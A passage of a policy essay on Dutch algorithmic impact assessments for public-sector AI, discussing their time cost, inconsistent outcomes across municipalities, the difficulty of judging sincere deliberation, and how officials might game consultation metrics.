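IAMA takes few working hours. Its recommended sessions last five hours in total, so a group of four to seven people would spend 20 to 35 hours in meetings, plus time for preparation and legal research. That is little compared with the roughly €500,000 that Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. The bigger problem is how long the process takes from start to finish. The ten assessments took from a week to a year and a half, partly because organisations struggled to bring everyone together. A citizens' jury takes even longer. Governments that want to move quickly on AI will be tempted to hold the discussion after they have signed the contract.

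Inconsistency is harder to avoid. Two Dutch municipalities could buy the same fraud model, discuss it conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions. This difference may be legitimate if their residents want different things, but much less so if it arose only because one municipality had a better lawyer. Straatman and colleagues suggest coordinating assessments between municipalities that use the same algorithm. This would save time and reduce arbitrary differences, but could make the later discussions a formality.

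A regulator can see that a form is empty or a score is wrong, but it cannot easily tell whether a discussion was sincere. This makes open-ended guidance attractive to an organisation that wants to look responsible. Courts have some experience with this problem, because judges often require public bodies to give adequate reasons without telling them what to decide. Judges could treat "very open" as no reason at all. But a court acts only after someone brings a case, and most claimants never will.

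Consultation that changes nothing may do the most damage, since it takes people's time and lets the office say that it listened. A drafter could require every public body to publish the recommendations it received and what it did about each. Researchers could then compare bodies and count how often consultation changed a decision. Officials could game that figure too, for instance by accepting twenty suggestions about the wording of letters and rejecting the one about whether to score claimants at all.
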